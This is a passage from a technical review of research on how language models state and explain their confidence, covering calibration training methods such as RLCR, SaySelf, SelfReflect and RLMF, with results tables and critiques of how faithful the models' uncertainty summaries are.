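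Li and colleagues also asked the ConfTuner version of Llama to state its confidence before answering. Its average AUROC over five datasets fell from 0.674 to 0.643, and its ECE rose from 0.108 to 0.177. Giving the answer first therefore seems to help the model judge its confidence, although the model also hadn't been trained on the reversed order.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained one model to state a confidence after its reasoning and another to mark doubts during it. They trained the first model with the same reward as RLCR. Its ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and its accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. They didn't compare versions with and without a written account of the model's doubts, so the result shows only that the stated confidence can become well calibrated when it follows ordinary reasoning.

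For doubts during reasoning, Guo and colleagues trained the model to write a special marker whenever a step seemed unreliable. The reward depends on the marker and on the final answer:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No marker | 5 | −2 |
| Marker | 3.5 | 0 |

If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is 3.5p with a marker and 5p − 2(1 − p) = 7p − 2 without one. The marker gives a higher expected reward when p is below 4/7, or about 57%, assuming that writing it doesn't change the answer. After training, 58.7% of wrong answers had a marker, up from 38.0%.

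Each marker shows where in the reasoning the doubt arose, which a confidence stated at the end doesn't show, but it gives no reason for the doubt. Its main use is to trigger a search for more information before the model commits to an answer.

### Number-only training can change the reasoning

A model trained only on confidence numbers may still start to write about its doubts. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* describes this in Llama 3.2 3B, which is smaller than the models in most of these experiments. The model was trained on GSM8K problems, and the confidence label was the share of its sampled solutions that were correct. Nothing in the training rewarded it for checking its work.

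After this training, about 20% of the model's solutions included checks of its own work, up from under 1.5%. Typical phrases were "recalculate" and "let me double-check". Solutions with the lowest confidence were nearly five times as long as the untrained model's average.

| GSM8K, Llama 3.2 3B | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.506 | 0.207 | 68.7% | 227 |
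| Confidence labels | 0.813 | 0.057 | 71.3% | 289 |
| Random labels | not given | about 0.11 | 69.2% | 239 |

With random labels as a control, most of the extra length disappeared, so the longer reasoning seems to depend on labels that reflect real difficulty. But ECE still fell from 0.207 to about 0.11, roughly two thirds of the full improvement. Much of the gain in calibration can apparently come from learning to state less extreme numbers, without learning which answers are uncertain. An AUROC for the random-label model would show whether it had learned anything more.

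The researchers interpret the longer solutions as the model compensating for low confidence, but this is hard to establish because the model checks its work before stating its confidence. The checking may lower the stated confidence, or a hard problem may cause both the extra checking and the low confidence. Training the stated confidence can affect the reasoning because the same parameters produce both.

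A model trained to give only a confidence number might still check its answer earlier in the response. In that case, comparing it with a model trained to write rationales would understate how much writing helps. Researchers need to read the outputs of both groups, or at least compare their lengths.

When the researchers asked for a confidence before the reasoning, accuracy fell below the original model's. The drop was largest when nothing in the training kept the reasoning close to the original model's. Asking for the confidence after the answer avoided the drop.

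### More reasoning or better reasoning?

Reasoning for longer can improve confidence even when it doesn't improve the answers. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested this on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 without any extra training. They gave it 270 questions and controlled how long it reasoned before answering. If it was about to stop early, the software added "Wait" to make it continue.

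With no reasoning, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, AUROC rose to 0.80 and accuracy from 41% to 63%. On questions that only required recalling a fact, about 220 tokens of reasoning raised accuracy only from 51% to 53%, but raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84.

These experiments only partly test uncertainty rationales, because the reasoning came before the answer and could change it. But the model was prompted to keep re-evaluating its confidence as it reasoned, so its reasoning probably included some of what a rationale would contain.

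Models appear to have some information about their uncertainty before they write about it, and writing can add to that information or make it easier to use. Podolak and Verma go further than their evidence when they conclude that the model has no direct access to its own uncertainty and has to write out alternatives to discover it. An AUROC of 0.66 on factual questions with no reasoning is better than guessing, and Kumaran and colleagues found a usable confidence signal inside Gemma immediately after its answer.

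More reasoning doesn't always help. Damani and colleagues cite Yoon and colleagues (2025) and Mei and colleagues (2025) as finding that reasoning models can improve their calibration by thinking slowly and examining their own reasoning. They also cite Mei and colleagues as finding that deeper reasoning can make such models more overconfident. A long argument for one answer may make that answer seem more likely to be correct.

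Comparing responses of similar length would help separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of extra computation. Podolak and Verma made one such comparison. They sampled ten short answers per question, about 220 tokens in total, and measured how much the answers disagreed. This disagreement had an AUROC of 0.88, while confidence stated after a single piece of reasoning of about the same length had an AUROC of 0.72. The number of tokens is therefore not the only thing that matters. But the two methods also used different answers and computed their scores differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning's content.

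*Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) changes what the model writes about by having it list all the plausible answers and assign them probabilities that add up to 1. On open-ended questions, the list includes "None of the above". The answer with the highest probability becomes the final answer, and its probability is the stated confidence.

They trained models with the RLCR reward and three different instructions: state one confidence, give two guesses with a confidence for each, or give a full distribution. The results for Qwen3-4B were as follows:

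| The model writes | Multiple choice: AUROC | ECE | Open-ended: AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One confidence | 0.624 | 0.318 | 0.742 | 0.254 |
| Two guesses | 0.699 | 0.261 | 0.752 | 0.153 |
| A full distribution | 0.705 | 0.180 | 0.748 | 0.093 |

Accuracy was almost the same in all three cases. The full distribution gave much better calibration than a single confidence, but on open-ended questions it hardly improved the model's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. A longer prompt by Damani and colleagues, which gave detailed instructions for analysing uncertainty, did not produce the same gains. Requiring the model to divide up the probability seems to matter more than giving it extra guidance about how to reflect.

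Some of the benefit comes from rescaling the confidences so that they add up to 1. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to 1903 as the Howard Centre date, 0.6 to 1920 and 0.3 to 1841. These add up to 1.8, so dividing each by 1.8 gives 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. The model's confidence in 1903 falls by almost half without any new reasoning about the date.

Wang, Ma and Liu tested this by letting the untrained Qwen3-4B assign probabilities freely and then rescaling them with software. On multiple-choice questions, rescaling reduced ECE from 0.391 to 0.145, which was better than the 0.202 the model achieved when it had to make the probabilities add up itself. AUROC was slightly worse with software rescaling (0.645 against 0.670), and the gap was larger on open-ended questions. So reasoning about how to divide the probability may help the model rank its answers, but a simple calculation can remove much of the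 overconfidence.

SaySelf's rationales also name alternative answers, but the method doesn't require the probabilities of all the answers to sum to 1. A model can write that Welwyn Garden City is a strong possibility and then state a confidence of 0.9 in Letchworth. Requiring a numerical distribution over the answers would make that inconsistency visible.

### Can another model use the explanation?

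If an analysis contains information about whether an answer is right, another model should be able to use it. Damani and colleagues trained two sets of classifiers to predict whether answers were right. One set read the outputs of the correctness-only model, and the other read RLCR's outputs, including the analyses but not the stated confidences. The classifiers were Qwen models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

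At the two smaller sizes, the classifiers that read analyses had better Brier scores and ECE than those that did not. At 7 billion parameters, both kinds did about equally well. Damani and colleagues suggest that a large classifier can work out the relevant weaknesses from the solution alone, while a small one needs the analysis.

This means the analyses contain useful information, but a 7-billion-parameter model could perhaps get all of it from the solution. RLCR's own model is that size, so the test gives little reason to think the model learns much about an answer by reading its own analysis. The test has weaknesses, however. The two sets of classifiers read solutions by different models, and removing the number from RLCR's outputs leaves phrases such as "I am fairly sure", which reveal roughly the same confidence.

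Training for too long could also hide a benefit at the largest size. In *When Words Fall Short*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a full-size classifier's Brier score on unfamiliar datasets worsened from 0.184 to 0.258 with extended training, while its score on the training questions kept improving. They limited training to avoid this and ran a similar comparison on models of about 8 billion parameters. A classifier that read RLCR's outputs did worse on most measures than one that read a correctness-only model's outputs.

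The suggested explanation is that written self-assessment adds noise and dilutes the useful signals in the original reasoning. If that is right, an analysis can distract a reader that already understands the solution. But RLCR and correctness-only training also produce different solutions, so the analysis may not be the cause.

In the same paper, Xu, Wang and colleagues tried to make the reasoning more informative by rewarding the answering model when a separate classifier could tell from its response whether the answer was right. The answering model didn't have to state a confidence. They alternated between training the answering model and training the classifier over several rounds. The classifier's AUROC was up to 0.043 higher than that of a classifier reading outputs from a model rewarded only for correctness. Training can therefore make text more useful for judging an answer by rewarding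 that usefulness directly, whereas RLCR rewards it only indirectly, through the confidence the model states after its reasoning.

For a small classifier or a human reader, an analysis may still be valuable even if the model that wrote it gains nothing.

### Does the number depend on the words?

A rationale could come before a good confidence without influencing it. Damani and colleagues provide indirect evidence on this. When their model analyzed the same solution and answer 16 times, it gave similar confidences. The confidences varied noticeably more when the model also wrote a new solution each time, which suggests that the confidence depends more on the solution than on the particular analysis.

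There are two sources of variation when the solution is fixed. The analyses differ, and the model may also choose a different number after the same analysis. In symbols, if c is the confidence and r is the analysis,

Var(c) = Var(E[c | r]) + E[Var(c | r)]

The first term on the right is the variation due to the analyses, and the second is the variation that would remain if the analysis stayed the same. Damani and colleagues measured the total. Because neither term can be negative, a small total means the ordinary differences between analyses had little effect on the number.

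The modest benefit from averaging confidences follows from the same fact. For confidences c₁ to c_K with mean c̄, and an outcome y of 1 or 0,

average of (cᵢ − y)² = (c̄ − y)² + variance of the cᵢ

Averaging removes the variance term. If the confidences for a typical answer have a standard deviation of 0.1, averaging many of them lowers the Brier score by only 0.01.

A confidence that varies little may still depend on the analysis. If all 16 analyses express doubt about the town, the model may give 0.6 every time because of that doubt. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare analyses with different content.

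Podolak and Verma tested whether a separate reader could predict the model's uncertainty from its reasoning alone. They had GPT-4o mini read up to about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, list the candidate answers and predict which one the model would choose. The more evenly GPT-4o mini spread its prediction over the candidates, the more uncertain they took the model to be.

With the longest reasoning, this outside score detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for the model's own confidence. The two scores were about equally useful, but they were only moderately correlated (0.57) and often disagreed about particular questions. The test may have helped the outside reader, because the prompt for listing candidates asked for the correct answer to be included. Every wrong answer therefore had at least one rival on the list, while a right answer might have had none.

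Even a perfect match between the explanation and the stated confidence would not prove that the model used the explanation to choose the confidence. An internal signal could shape both, and an outside reader would see the same agreement.

None of these teams changed the words of a rationale and then observed the number. Such an experiment would be fairly simple. For the Howard Centre question, researchers could fix the answer at 1903 and give the model different text before it states its confidence:

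- its own analysis, which says that the town might be Welwyn Garden City
- the same analysis without that sentence
- an analysis that expresses doubt about Letchworth's founding date instead
- unrelated text of the same length

If deleting the sentence about Welwyn raises the confidence, the confidence depends on the doubt in that sentence. If unrelated text improves the confidence as much as the original analysis does, the improvement probably comes from the extra computation. If the confidence stays the same in all four cases, it was probably determined before the model wrote the analysis.

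The edits would need some care, because text that a model would never write itself can disrupt its output in ways unrelated to the doubts. Researchers could reduce this risk by sampling many analyses of the same answer and using the ones that express different doubts.

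## Do the explanations match the answers the model would give?

Xu and colleagues report that SaySelf's rationales mostly match the answers the model gives when sampled, but their grades came from GPT-4, the model that wrote the training rationales. Kirchhof and colleagues tested 20 other models with a stricter measure they built. Those models generally couldn't describe, in a single response, the range of answers they would give, and fine-tuning one of them on good descriptions didn't reliably help with new questions. SaySelf was not among the models tested, so it may do better.

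### GPT-4's grades for SaySelf

To grade a rationale, Xu and colleagues sampled and clustered responses to the question, much as they had for the training data. They gave GPT-4 the rationale, one response from each cluster and the cluster frequencies, and had it grade out of 10 how well the rationale explained the disagreement among the responses. The other methods don't produce rationales, so they prompted those models to explain the confidence they had stated. They graded rationales for 100 questions from each test set.

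| Test set | Untrained model | Best of the other methods | SaySelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 6.5 | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 7.8 | 7.8 | 8.6 |
| StrategyQA | 5.9 | 8.1 | 5.5 |
| FEVER | 6.2 | 7.6 | 7.8 |
| HaluEval | 7.5 | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| ParaRel | 7.0 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

SaySelf had the highest grade on five of the six sets. Its average was 7.7, compared with 6.8 for the untrained model, so most of that grade did not depend on the training.

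Xu and colleagues attribute the low grade on StrategyQA to its true/false questions, which usually leave only one or two different responses to compare and make the grades erratic. They may be right, but SaySelf may also add doubts when the samples largely agree, and the grades aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

GPT-4's instructions are a bigger problem. The prompt for grading rationales includes the same *Sky High* example as the prompt for writing them, with a grade of 9. As noted earlier, that rationale contains an invented confusion and uses vague wording in place of percentages. The comment justifying the grade calls it clear, well structured and logical. Every time GPT-4 graded a rationale, its prompt therefore included a text with these faults that had received nearly full marks. SaySelf's model, unlike the others, had also been trained on thousands of rationales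 based on that example.

As a check, two PhD students graded 200 cases using GPT-4's instructions. The rank correlation between their average grades and GPT-4's was 0.89, where 1 means an identical ordering. GPT-4's grades therefore didn't just reflect a bias toward its own style that people would reject. But people who follow the same instructions may make the same mistakes, and a few obviously bad rationales can produce a high correlation even if the graders can't tell a good rationale from a fairly good one. Xu and colleagues don't report how well the two students agreed with each other.

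They also give no grade for the model before reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether that stage made the rationales more or less faithful.

The Howard Centre question is better evidence in some ways. The trained model's rationale mentioned Cambridge and 1841, which also appear in its samples. Cambridge was never a garden city, so a model merely listing plausible towns would be unlikely to name it, and the rationale therefore seems to reflect something specific to this model. But this is one of only two examples in the paper, and the team doesn't say whether the question was in the training data. If it was, the model may have been recalling GPT-4's summary of its earlier samples.

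### Filling in a hidden word

Kirchhof and colleagues measure faithfulness by comparing predictions made from the summary with predictions made from the samples, rather than by asking a model for a grade. By their definition, a perfect summary is as useful as the samples for predicting the model's next answer. Comparing predictions of whole answers is difficult, so they compare predictions of single words. They prove that, under mild conditions, a summary is perfect if and only if these predictions match for every word.

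The *SelfReflect score* is calculated as follows:

1. Sample 50 answers from the model as a reference, and 50 answers to test on.
2. Hide one word in a test answer.
3. Ask a second model, the judge, to fill the gap using only the summary, and record the probability it gives to every possible word.
4. Ask it again, using the 50 reference answers instead of the summary.
5. Measure the distance between the two sets of probabilities.

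The judge is Qwen2.5 7B. The software repeats steps 2 to 5 for every word except common ones such as "the", then averages over all the test answers and 1,000 questions per dataset. For one hidden word, the distance is

½ Σᵥ |p(v | q, S, B₋ᵢ) − p(v | q, A, B₋ᵢ)|

Here q is the question, S is the summary, A is the set of reference answers, B₋ᵢ is the test answer with word i hidden, and v runs over the tokens (words or parts of words) the judge could write. The distance is 0 if the two predictions are identical and 1 if they have no overlap.

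The paper illustrates this with a question about Australia's first prime minister. The summary says the model is 70% sure it was Edmund Barton, elected in 1901, but that it could also have been Andrew Fisher or Edmund Deakin. The judge has to complete the sentence "The first Australian Prime Minister Edmund _ was elected in 1901."

| Word | Probability from the summary | Probability from the samples |
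|---|---|---|
| Barton | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Deakin | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Fisher | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The distance is ½ × (0.08 + 0.10 + 0.00) = 0.09, ignoring the words not shown. If the summary had mentioned only Barton, the judge might have given Barton 0.97 and the other two 0.01 each (invented numbers). The distance would then double to ½ × (0.19 + 0.17 + 0.00) = 0.18.

The software first flattens the judge's probabilities, using a temperature of 5. Without this step, the judge tends to put almost all its probability on one word, so two predictions would look completely different even if their top words were synonyms.

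An example from the paper, about the first Nobel Prize in physics, makes the scores easier to interpret. Of seven sampled answers, four named Wilhelm Röntgen, two named Hendrik Lorentz and Pieter Zeeman, and one named Henri Becquerel. Scores here and below are multiplied by 1,000, and lower is better.

| Summary | Score |
|---|---|
| Röntgen | 102 |
| Most likely Becquerel, but possibly one of the others | 92 |
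| Most likely Röntgen, but possibly one of the others | 84 |
| The same, with Röntgen's discovery of X-rays | 78 |

A difference of a few points can therefore reflect a real difference in content, and even a good summary scores far from zero. The score depends heavily on whether a summary names the alternatives, so the summary with the wrong favourite still scores better than the one that names only Röntgen. Details that a reader may not need also improve the score. A short rationale that points to the one fact worth checking could score worse than a longer text that also covers X-rays.

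### How well does the score work?

To test SelfReflect, Kirchhof and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash write summaries of known quality for 3,000 questions. They then counted how often SelfReflect gave the better summary the better score. They did the same with a judge model that graded summaries using a prompt adapted from SaySelf's.

| Better summary | Worse summary | SelfReflect | Judge with adapted SaySelf prompt |
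|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Key facts changed | 98.8% | 98.3% |
| Complete | Some possibilities or details missing | 93.2% | 47.3% |
| Alternatives ranked in words | Most common answer only | 85.3% | 19.4% |
| Alternatives with percentages | Alternatives joined by "or" | 80.1% | 35.1% |

The grading judge was good at spotting summaries with false content but poor at spotting omissions. Some of its failures may be ties, because two summaries can easily get the same grade on a scale from 0 to 10. The results were similar when the researchers wrote the summaries for 334 questions themselves. SelfReflect rated the complete summary better in 94.6% of cases, and the judge did so in 54.2%.

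This comparison casts doubt on SaySelf's grades but doesn't refute them. The judge was Qwen2.5 7B, a much smaller model than GPT-4, and GPT-4 might notice omissions that Qwen misses. The grading prompt also did slightly better than SelfReflect on individual multiple-choice questions with explicit percentages. Its grades had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the true distances, compared with 0.65 for SelfReflect. Both methods ranked the types of summary perfectly when averaged over the whole dataset.

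SelfReflect mostly agrees with human judgments. In a study with 200 trivia questions, five raters read ten sampled answers and chose the better of two summaries. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, SelfReflect's agreement with the majority was 0.69, close to the 0.72 between individual raters. The grading judge reached 0.52. When the choice was between a good summary and the model's plain answer, the judge's agreement with people was about zero.

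### One-pass summaries against real samples

With a working measure, the team could test whether models are able to describe their own answer distributions. They used 1,000 questions from each of three sets, Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and compared several kinds of response:

- a plain answer, with no attempt to describe uncertainty
- a one-pass summary, for which the prompt asks the model to cover the main possible answers and say which are likelier
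- a one-pass summary written after reasoning about the possibilities
- a summary of 10 or 20 real samples, which the model reads before writing

The table shows the average SelfReflect score for the 16 instruction-tuned models and for five of them individually.

| Model | Plain answer | One pass | One pass after reasoning | 10 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 | 98 | 103 | 105 | 93 | 92 |
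| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 94 | 94 | 92 | 87 | 87 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96 | 99 | 101 | 91 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 85 | 84 |
| Ministral 8B | 107 | 106 | 105 | 101 | 100 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 97 | 96 |

For most models, trying to describe the uncertainty in one pass made the response less faithful than a plain answer. Reasoning first usually made it even less faithful, and beat the plain answer on only three of the 16 models, by one or two points. Larger models had no clear advantage. All 16 are open models from 2024 and 2025, so newer models might do better.

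Summaries of 10 real samples were better than plain answers for 14 of the 16 models, and summaries of 20 were better for 15. The exceptions were among the smallest models, which may be poor at summarising anything. Adding more samples helped little. On TriviaQA, going from 10 to 100 improved Qwen2.5 72B's score only from 84 to 82. Its summaries were also about as good as people's. On one set of questions, people who summarised Qwen2.5 72B's answers scored 90, and the model scored 88.

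These results show that most of the models can write a faithful summary when they are given the answers, but fail when they have to predict those answers themselves.

A plain answer is hard to beat when the model always gives the same answer, because it is then the ideal summary. This was the case for Qwen2.5 72B on half the questions. But the model's one-pass summaries also did worse than its plain answers on SimpleQA, where it had much more uncertainty to describe and always gave the same answer to only 18% of questions. Its plain answers scored 95 (lower is better), its one-pass summaries 99 or 100, and its summaries of 10 samples 88.

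The team also tested four reasoning models, which can write long chains of thought before responding:

| Model | Plain answer | One pass, with reasoning | 10 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 96 | 105 | 91 | 90 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 32B | 96 | 108 | 91 | 90 |
| Qwen3 32B | 93 | 96 | 86 | 85 |
| Qwen3 8B | 103 | 104 | 90 | 89 |

The first two rows, for QwQ and the DeepSeek model, are weaker evidence than they look because those models were describing another model's answers. The team couldn't switch off their reasoning, so it took the plain answers and the samples from Qwen2.5 32B, the instruction-tuned model on which it says both were based. The two Qwen3 models described their own answers, and their one-pass summaries were only one and three points worse than plain answers. Reasoning about their uncertainty still didn't improve their scores, while reading ten samples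 improved them by 13 and 7 points.

Faithful summaries don't have to be long. When Qwen2.5 72B summarised 50 of its own answers per TriviaQA question, about half of the summaries contained a single answer and another 45% or so gave two or three options. In the remaining 5%, the answers varied so much that the summary became a list. For example, when the question was which company had moved production from Malmesbury in Wiltshire to Malaysia, the summary listed seven companies, starting with Smiths Aerospace. Kirchhof and colleagues suggest that a reader might prefer to be told that it was a large British technology firm and that the model isn't sure which.

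### Doubts in the wrong places

To find out what goes wrong, the team took the one-pass summaries that Qwen2.5 72B wrote after reasoning and had Gemini classify each as certain (one answer) or uncertain (several answers). Gemini also classified the sampled answers. The percentages below are out of 1,500 questions.

| | Certain summary | Uncertain summary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples agree | 18% | 36% | 54% |
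| Samples disagree | 7% | 39% | 46% |
| Total | 25% | 75% | 100% |

The most common mistake, on 36% of questions, was to offer alternatives when the sampled answers agreed. For example, the model consistently gave 1988 as the year of the artist Tatsuo Miyajima's first solo exhibition, but its summary added that it could have been as early as 1986.

The summaries were certain more often when the samples agreed, so Kirchhof and colleagues' description of the two as nearly independent is a little too strong. The summary was certain in 33% of cases (18/54) when the samples agreed and in 15% (7/46) when they disagreed. If the two were unrelated, both figures would be 25%. With 1,500 questions, a gap this large is very unlikely to be chance.

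The samples agreed in 18 of 25 cases (72%) when the summary expressed certainty, compared with 36 of 75 (48%) when it expressed uncertainty. A summary that expresses certainty therefore carries some information, but one that expresses uncertainty is nearly useless as a warning to readers, because the samples are about as likely to agree as to disagree.

Some of the link also comes from mixing easy and hard datasets. The model's answers and its summaries were both more certain on TriviaQA than on SimpleQA, and this alone creates a correlation. Within each dataset, the link is weaker or absent:

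| Dataset | Certain summaries when samples agree | Certain summaries when samples disagree |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 42% | 19% |
| Natural Questions | 29% | 20% |
| SimpleQA | 9% | 12% |

These figures come from rounded percentages, and the reversal on SimpleQA involves only about ten summaries that expressed certainty where the samples agreed, so it could easily be chance. The model seems somewhat able to identify the kinds of questions that are hard for it, but much less able to tell whether its answers to a particular question vary.

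The classification can also count an unfaithful summary as a match, because it doesn't check which alternatives the summary names. One question asked for the founding date of Valdivia, a municipality in Colombia. The summary offered two dates in 1679. The ten sampled answers shown in the paper give ten different dates between 1616 and 1886, none in 1679. This still counts as a match because both the summary and the samples are uncertain.

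These results also show a gap in SaySelf's test. Xu and colleagues gave priority to questions with several distinct responses, so GPT-4 mostly graded rationales for questions where the model's responses disagreed. A model that produced unfounded doubts about questions it always answers the same way could still have earned high grades.

### Training on faithful summaries

Prompting may be a poor way to get faithful summaries, so the team also collected 10,000 summaries of real samples and fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, with its reasoning switched off, to write such summaries in one pass. They trained one version on questions from Natural Questions (NQ) and another on questions from TriviaQA.

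| | Trained on NQ: training questions | New NQ | TriviaQA | Trained on TriviaQA: training questions | New TriviaQA | NQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 93 | 94 | 95 | 98 | 95 | 94 |
| 5 epochs | 90 | 92 | 96 | 96 | 96 | 92 |
| 10 epochs | 89 | 94 | 98 | 94 | 97 | 94 |
| 20 epochs | 87 | 93 | 98 | 92 | 98 | 94 |

On the training questions, the summaries kept getting more faithful, gaining six points in total for both versions. On new questions, most scores stayed level or got worse. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that the model memorised individual summaries instead of learning a general way to describe its own answers.

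The one exception is that scores on new Natural Questions items improved by two points after five epochs. The gain was the same whichever dataset the model had trained on, and both versions got slightly worse on TriviaQA, which suggests a general change in style. For example, learning to mention alternatives more often would help on Natural Questions, where models' answers tend to vary more, and hurt on TriviaQA. Most or all of the gain disappeared with further training.

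The team also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), with the summaries as the preferred responses and plain answers as the rejected ones. Most of the resulting models scored worse than the untrained model, even on the training questions.

This is a single experiment on one 8-billion-parameter model. It used adapters, which train a small set of added parameters and leave the original ones unchanged. More varied data or a different training method might work better. But the experiment directly tests whether training a model to imitate faithful summaries teaches it to write new ones, and this model mostly didn't learn to.

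### What this means for SaySelf

SaySelf's supervised stage also trains a model on descriptions of disagreements among its own sampled answers, in the hope that it learns to describe disagreements it hasn't sampled. The details differ in ways that could matter.

| | Kirchhof and colleagues | SaySelf |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B |
| Training data | 10,000 summaries | Drawn from 90,000 questions |
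| Author of the summaries | The model, after reading its samples | GPT-4 |
| What the model writes | A summary in place of an answer | A reasoned answer, then a rationale and a confidence |
| Later training | DPO in some versions | Reinforcement learning on the confidence |

SaySelf's biggest advantage may be its format, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it describes its uncertainty. Once it has written that the Howard Centre is in Letchworth, it only has to estimate whether it might have written another town. The Qwen model had to predict all its possible answers from the question alone. A larger set of questions is also harder to memorise.

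The reinforcement stage is less likely to help, because its reward doesn't depend on what the rationale contains.

SaySelf's rationales got encouraging grades on new questions, but the test may miss omissions and invented doubts. A similar but simpler method had a discouraging result on the stricter test. Together, these results make it doubtful that SaySelf's rationales are faithful in general, but they don't show that they aren't.

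Both teams have released their code, so researchers could test this directly by using SelfReflect to score the SaySelf model's answers to new questions, with and without the rationales. If the rationales are faithful, including them should improve the scores, especially on questions where the model's sampled answers disagree. Testing questions where the samples agree would help detect invented doubts. A third condition could replace each rationale with one that another model wrote for the same question and answer. If those rationales scored just as well, the doubts would reflect what is generally confusing about the question rather than anything particular to SaySelf's model.

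### A list of answers is not always a faithful one

A model can learn to list several answers in one pass without learning to describe its answer distribution. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning to write several different answers and a confidence for each. In one of their medical examples, the model gives tuberculosis a confidence of 0.40, and pneumonia and bronchitis 0.30 each.

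This looks like a summary of what the model would say if sampled repeatedly, but the reward compares it with the facts. With K answers aᵢ and confidences qᵢ, the reward is

(number of correct answers) − (1/K) Σ (qᵢ − correctᵢ)²

where correctᵢ is 1 if answer aᵢ is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose a model gives 1903 in 60% of its samples and 1920 in 35%, but on questions like this its second choice is right more often than its first. A faithful summary would report 1903 as the favourite. This reward favours giving 1920 the higher confidence.

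Training also requires the answers in a set to differ. On a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, they nearly always did. When Puri and colleagues sampled repeatedly from a model trained with ordinary RLCR, only about 62% of the answers in a set were distinct, and the samples took almost three times as many tokens. But if a model would give the same answer every time, a list of three different answers misrepresents what it would do, even though a list without repeats can be more useful to a doctor who wants to consider every plausible diagnosis.

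### RLMF trains the strength of the hedge

Reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback (RLMF), where *metacognition* means judging one's own performance, compares a model's words with its own samples. The method comes from *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. It trains models to give each sentence a confidence score rather than to explain their doubts. A second model then turns the scores into hedges such as "probably".

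The target for each sentence is how well it agrees with other responses to the same question. A judge model compares the sentence with each of those responses, and the target confidence is

1 − average inconsistency

where a response that supports the sentence has an inconsistency of 0, one that contradicts it has 1, and an unclear case has 0.5. Take the invented Howard Centre distribution again, with Letchworth in 60% of responses and other towns in 40%. For the sentence "The Howard Centre is in Letchworth", the target is 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.6. For "Letchworth became a garden city in 1903", the 40% of responses about other towns may neither support nor contradict the claim. Its target is then 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, even though none of the samples disputes it.

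The main reward is for confidences close to these targets, with further rewards for correct answers, accuracy-based calibration and the right format. The new part is a bonus for self-assessment. After each response, the model predicts how faithful its confidences were. The actual figure, F, is the share of sentences whose confidence is within 0.1 of the target. If the model's prediction is P, the software computes

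Z = 1 − (P − F)²

The method then multiplies the faithfulness part of the training signal by 1 + Z, but only for responses with above-average faithfulness. If three of four sentences are close to their targets, F is 0.75. A prediction of 0.95 then gives Z = 0.96 and a multiplier of 1.96, while a poor prediction of 0.25 gives Z = 0.75 and a multiplier of 1.75. Good self-assessment therefore makes these responses count somewhat more.

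After training, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rewrites the response with hedges that match the confidence levels. It is instructed not to add, remove or change any factual claim. It can turn the first Howard Centre sentence into "The Howard Centre is probably in Letchworth", but it can't add that the town might be Welwyn Garden City. The hedges show readers which sentence to check, which a single number at the end wouldn't, but they don't give the reason for the doubt or an alternative answer.

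Within those limits, the results are strong. The researchers used a faithfulness measure that runs from 0 to 1, where higher is better, and averaged it over ten datasets:

| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RLMF | RLMF, after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning here means the same training without the self-assessment bonus. On Qwen3 8B, it raised faithfulness from 0.53 to 0.75 on PopQA, the set of factual questions used for this stage, but lowered it from 0.54 to 0.20 on HaluEval. With the bonus, Qwen's faithfulness was at least 0.82 on all ten datasets.

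However, those datasets were not entirely new to the models. Before reinforcement learning, the models were fine-tuned on responses from all ten evaluation tasks, with confidences computed from each model's own samples, so they had already seen examples of the right confidences for every kind of question in the test. This can't explain why RLMF beat ordinary reinforcement learning, since both started from the same fine-tuning, but it makes the results weaker evidence of how the models would do on unfamiliar subjects.

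RLMF shows that an 8-billion-parameter model can learn to estimate roughly how often its samples would support a sentence it has just written. Writing a rationale is harder because the model must also predict what its other samples would contain. The failed attempt to train a model to write summaries required that prediction, which may be why it went worse, though the two projects also used different training methods.

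SelfReflect could provide the reward for a rationale's content that SaySelf and RLCR lack. The full calculation takes 67 minutes for 1,000 questions on eight high-end graphics processors, but Kirchhof and colleagues found that a rougher version takes less than a minute, and they suggest using it as a reward. Because the score doesn't penalise length, a model could do very well by writing out 50 separate answers instead of a summary. Researchers would have to limit or penalise length to get something a person would want to read.

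## Does disagreement between answers show what the model does not know?

When a model's sampled answers to a question disagree, the model often lacks a particular fact, which a good rationale can include. But the answers can also disagree because the question is ambiguous. The model can also give the same wrong answer in every sample, and then a faithful rationale would contain no doubt, because it can include only what is in the samples.

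### Naming the missing fact

The Howard Centre question takes two steps: find the town, then recall when it became a garden city. Xu and colleagues print one response from each of three clusters:

| Town | Year | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Letchworth | 1903 | The town (the year is right for Letchworth) |
| Welwyn Garden City | 1920 | Nothing |
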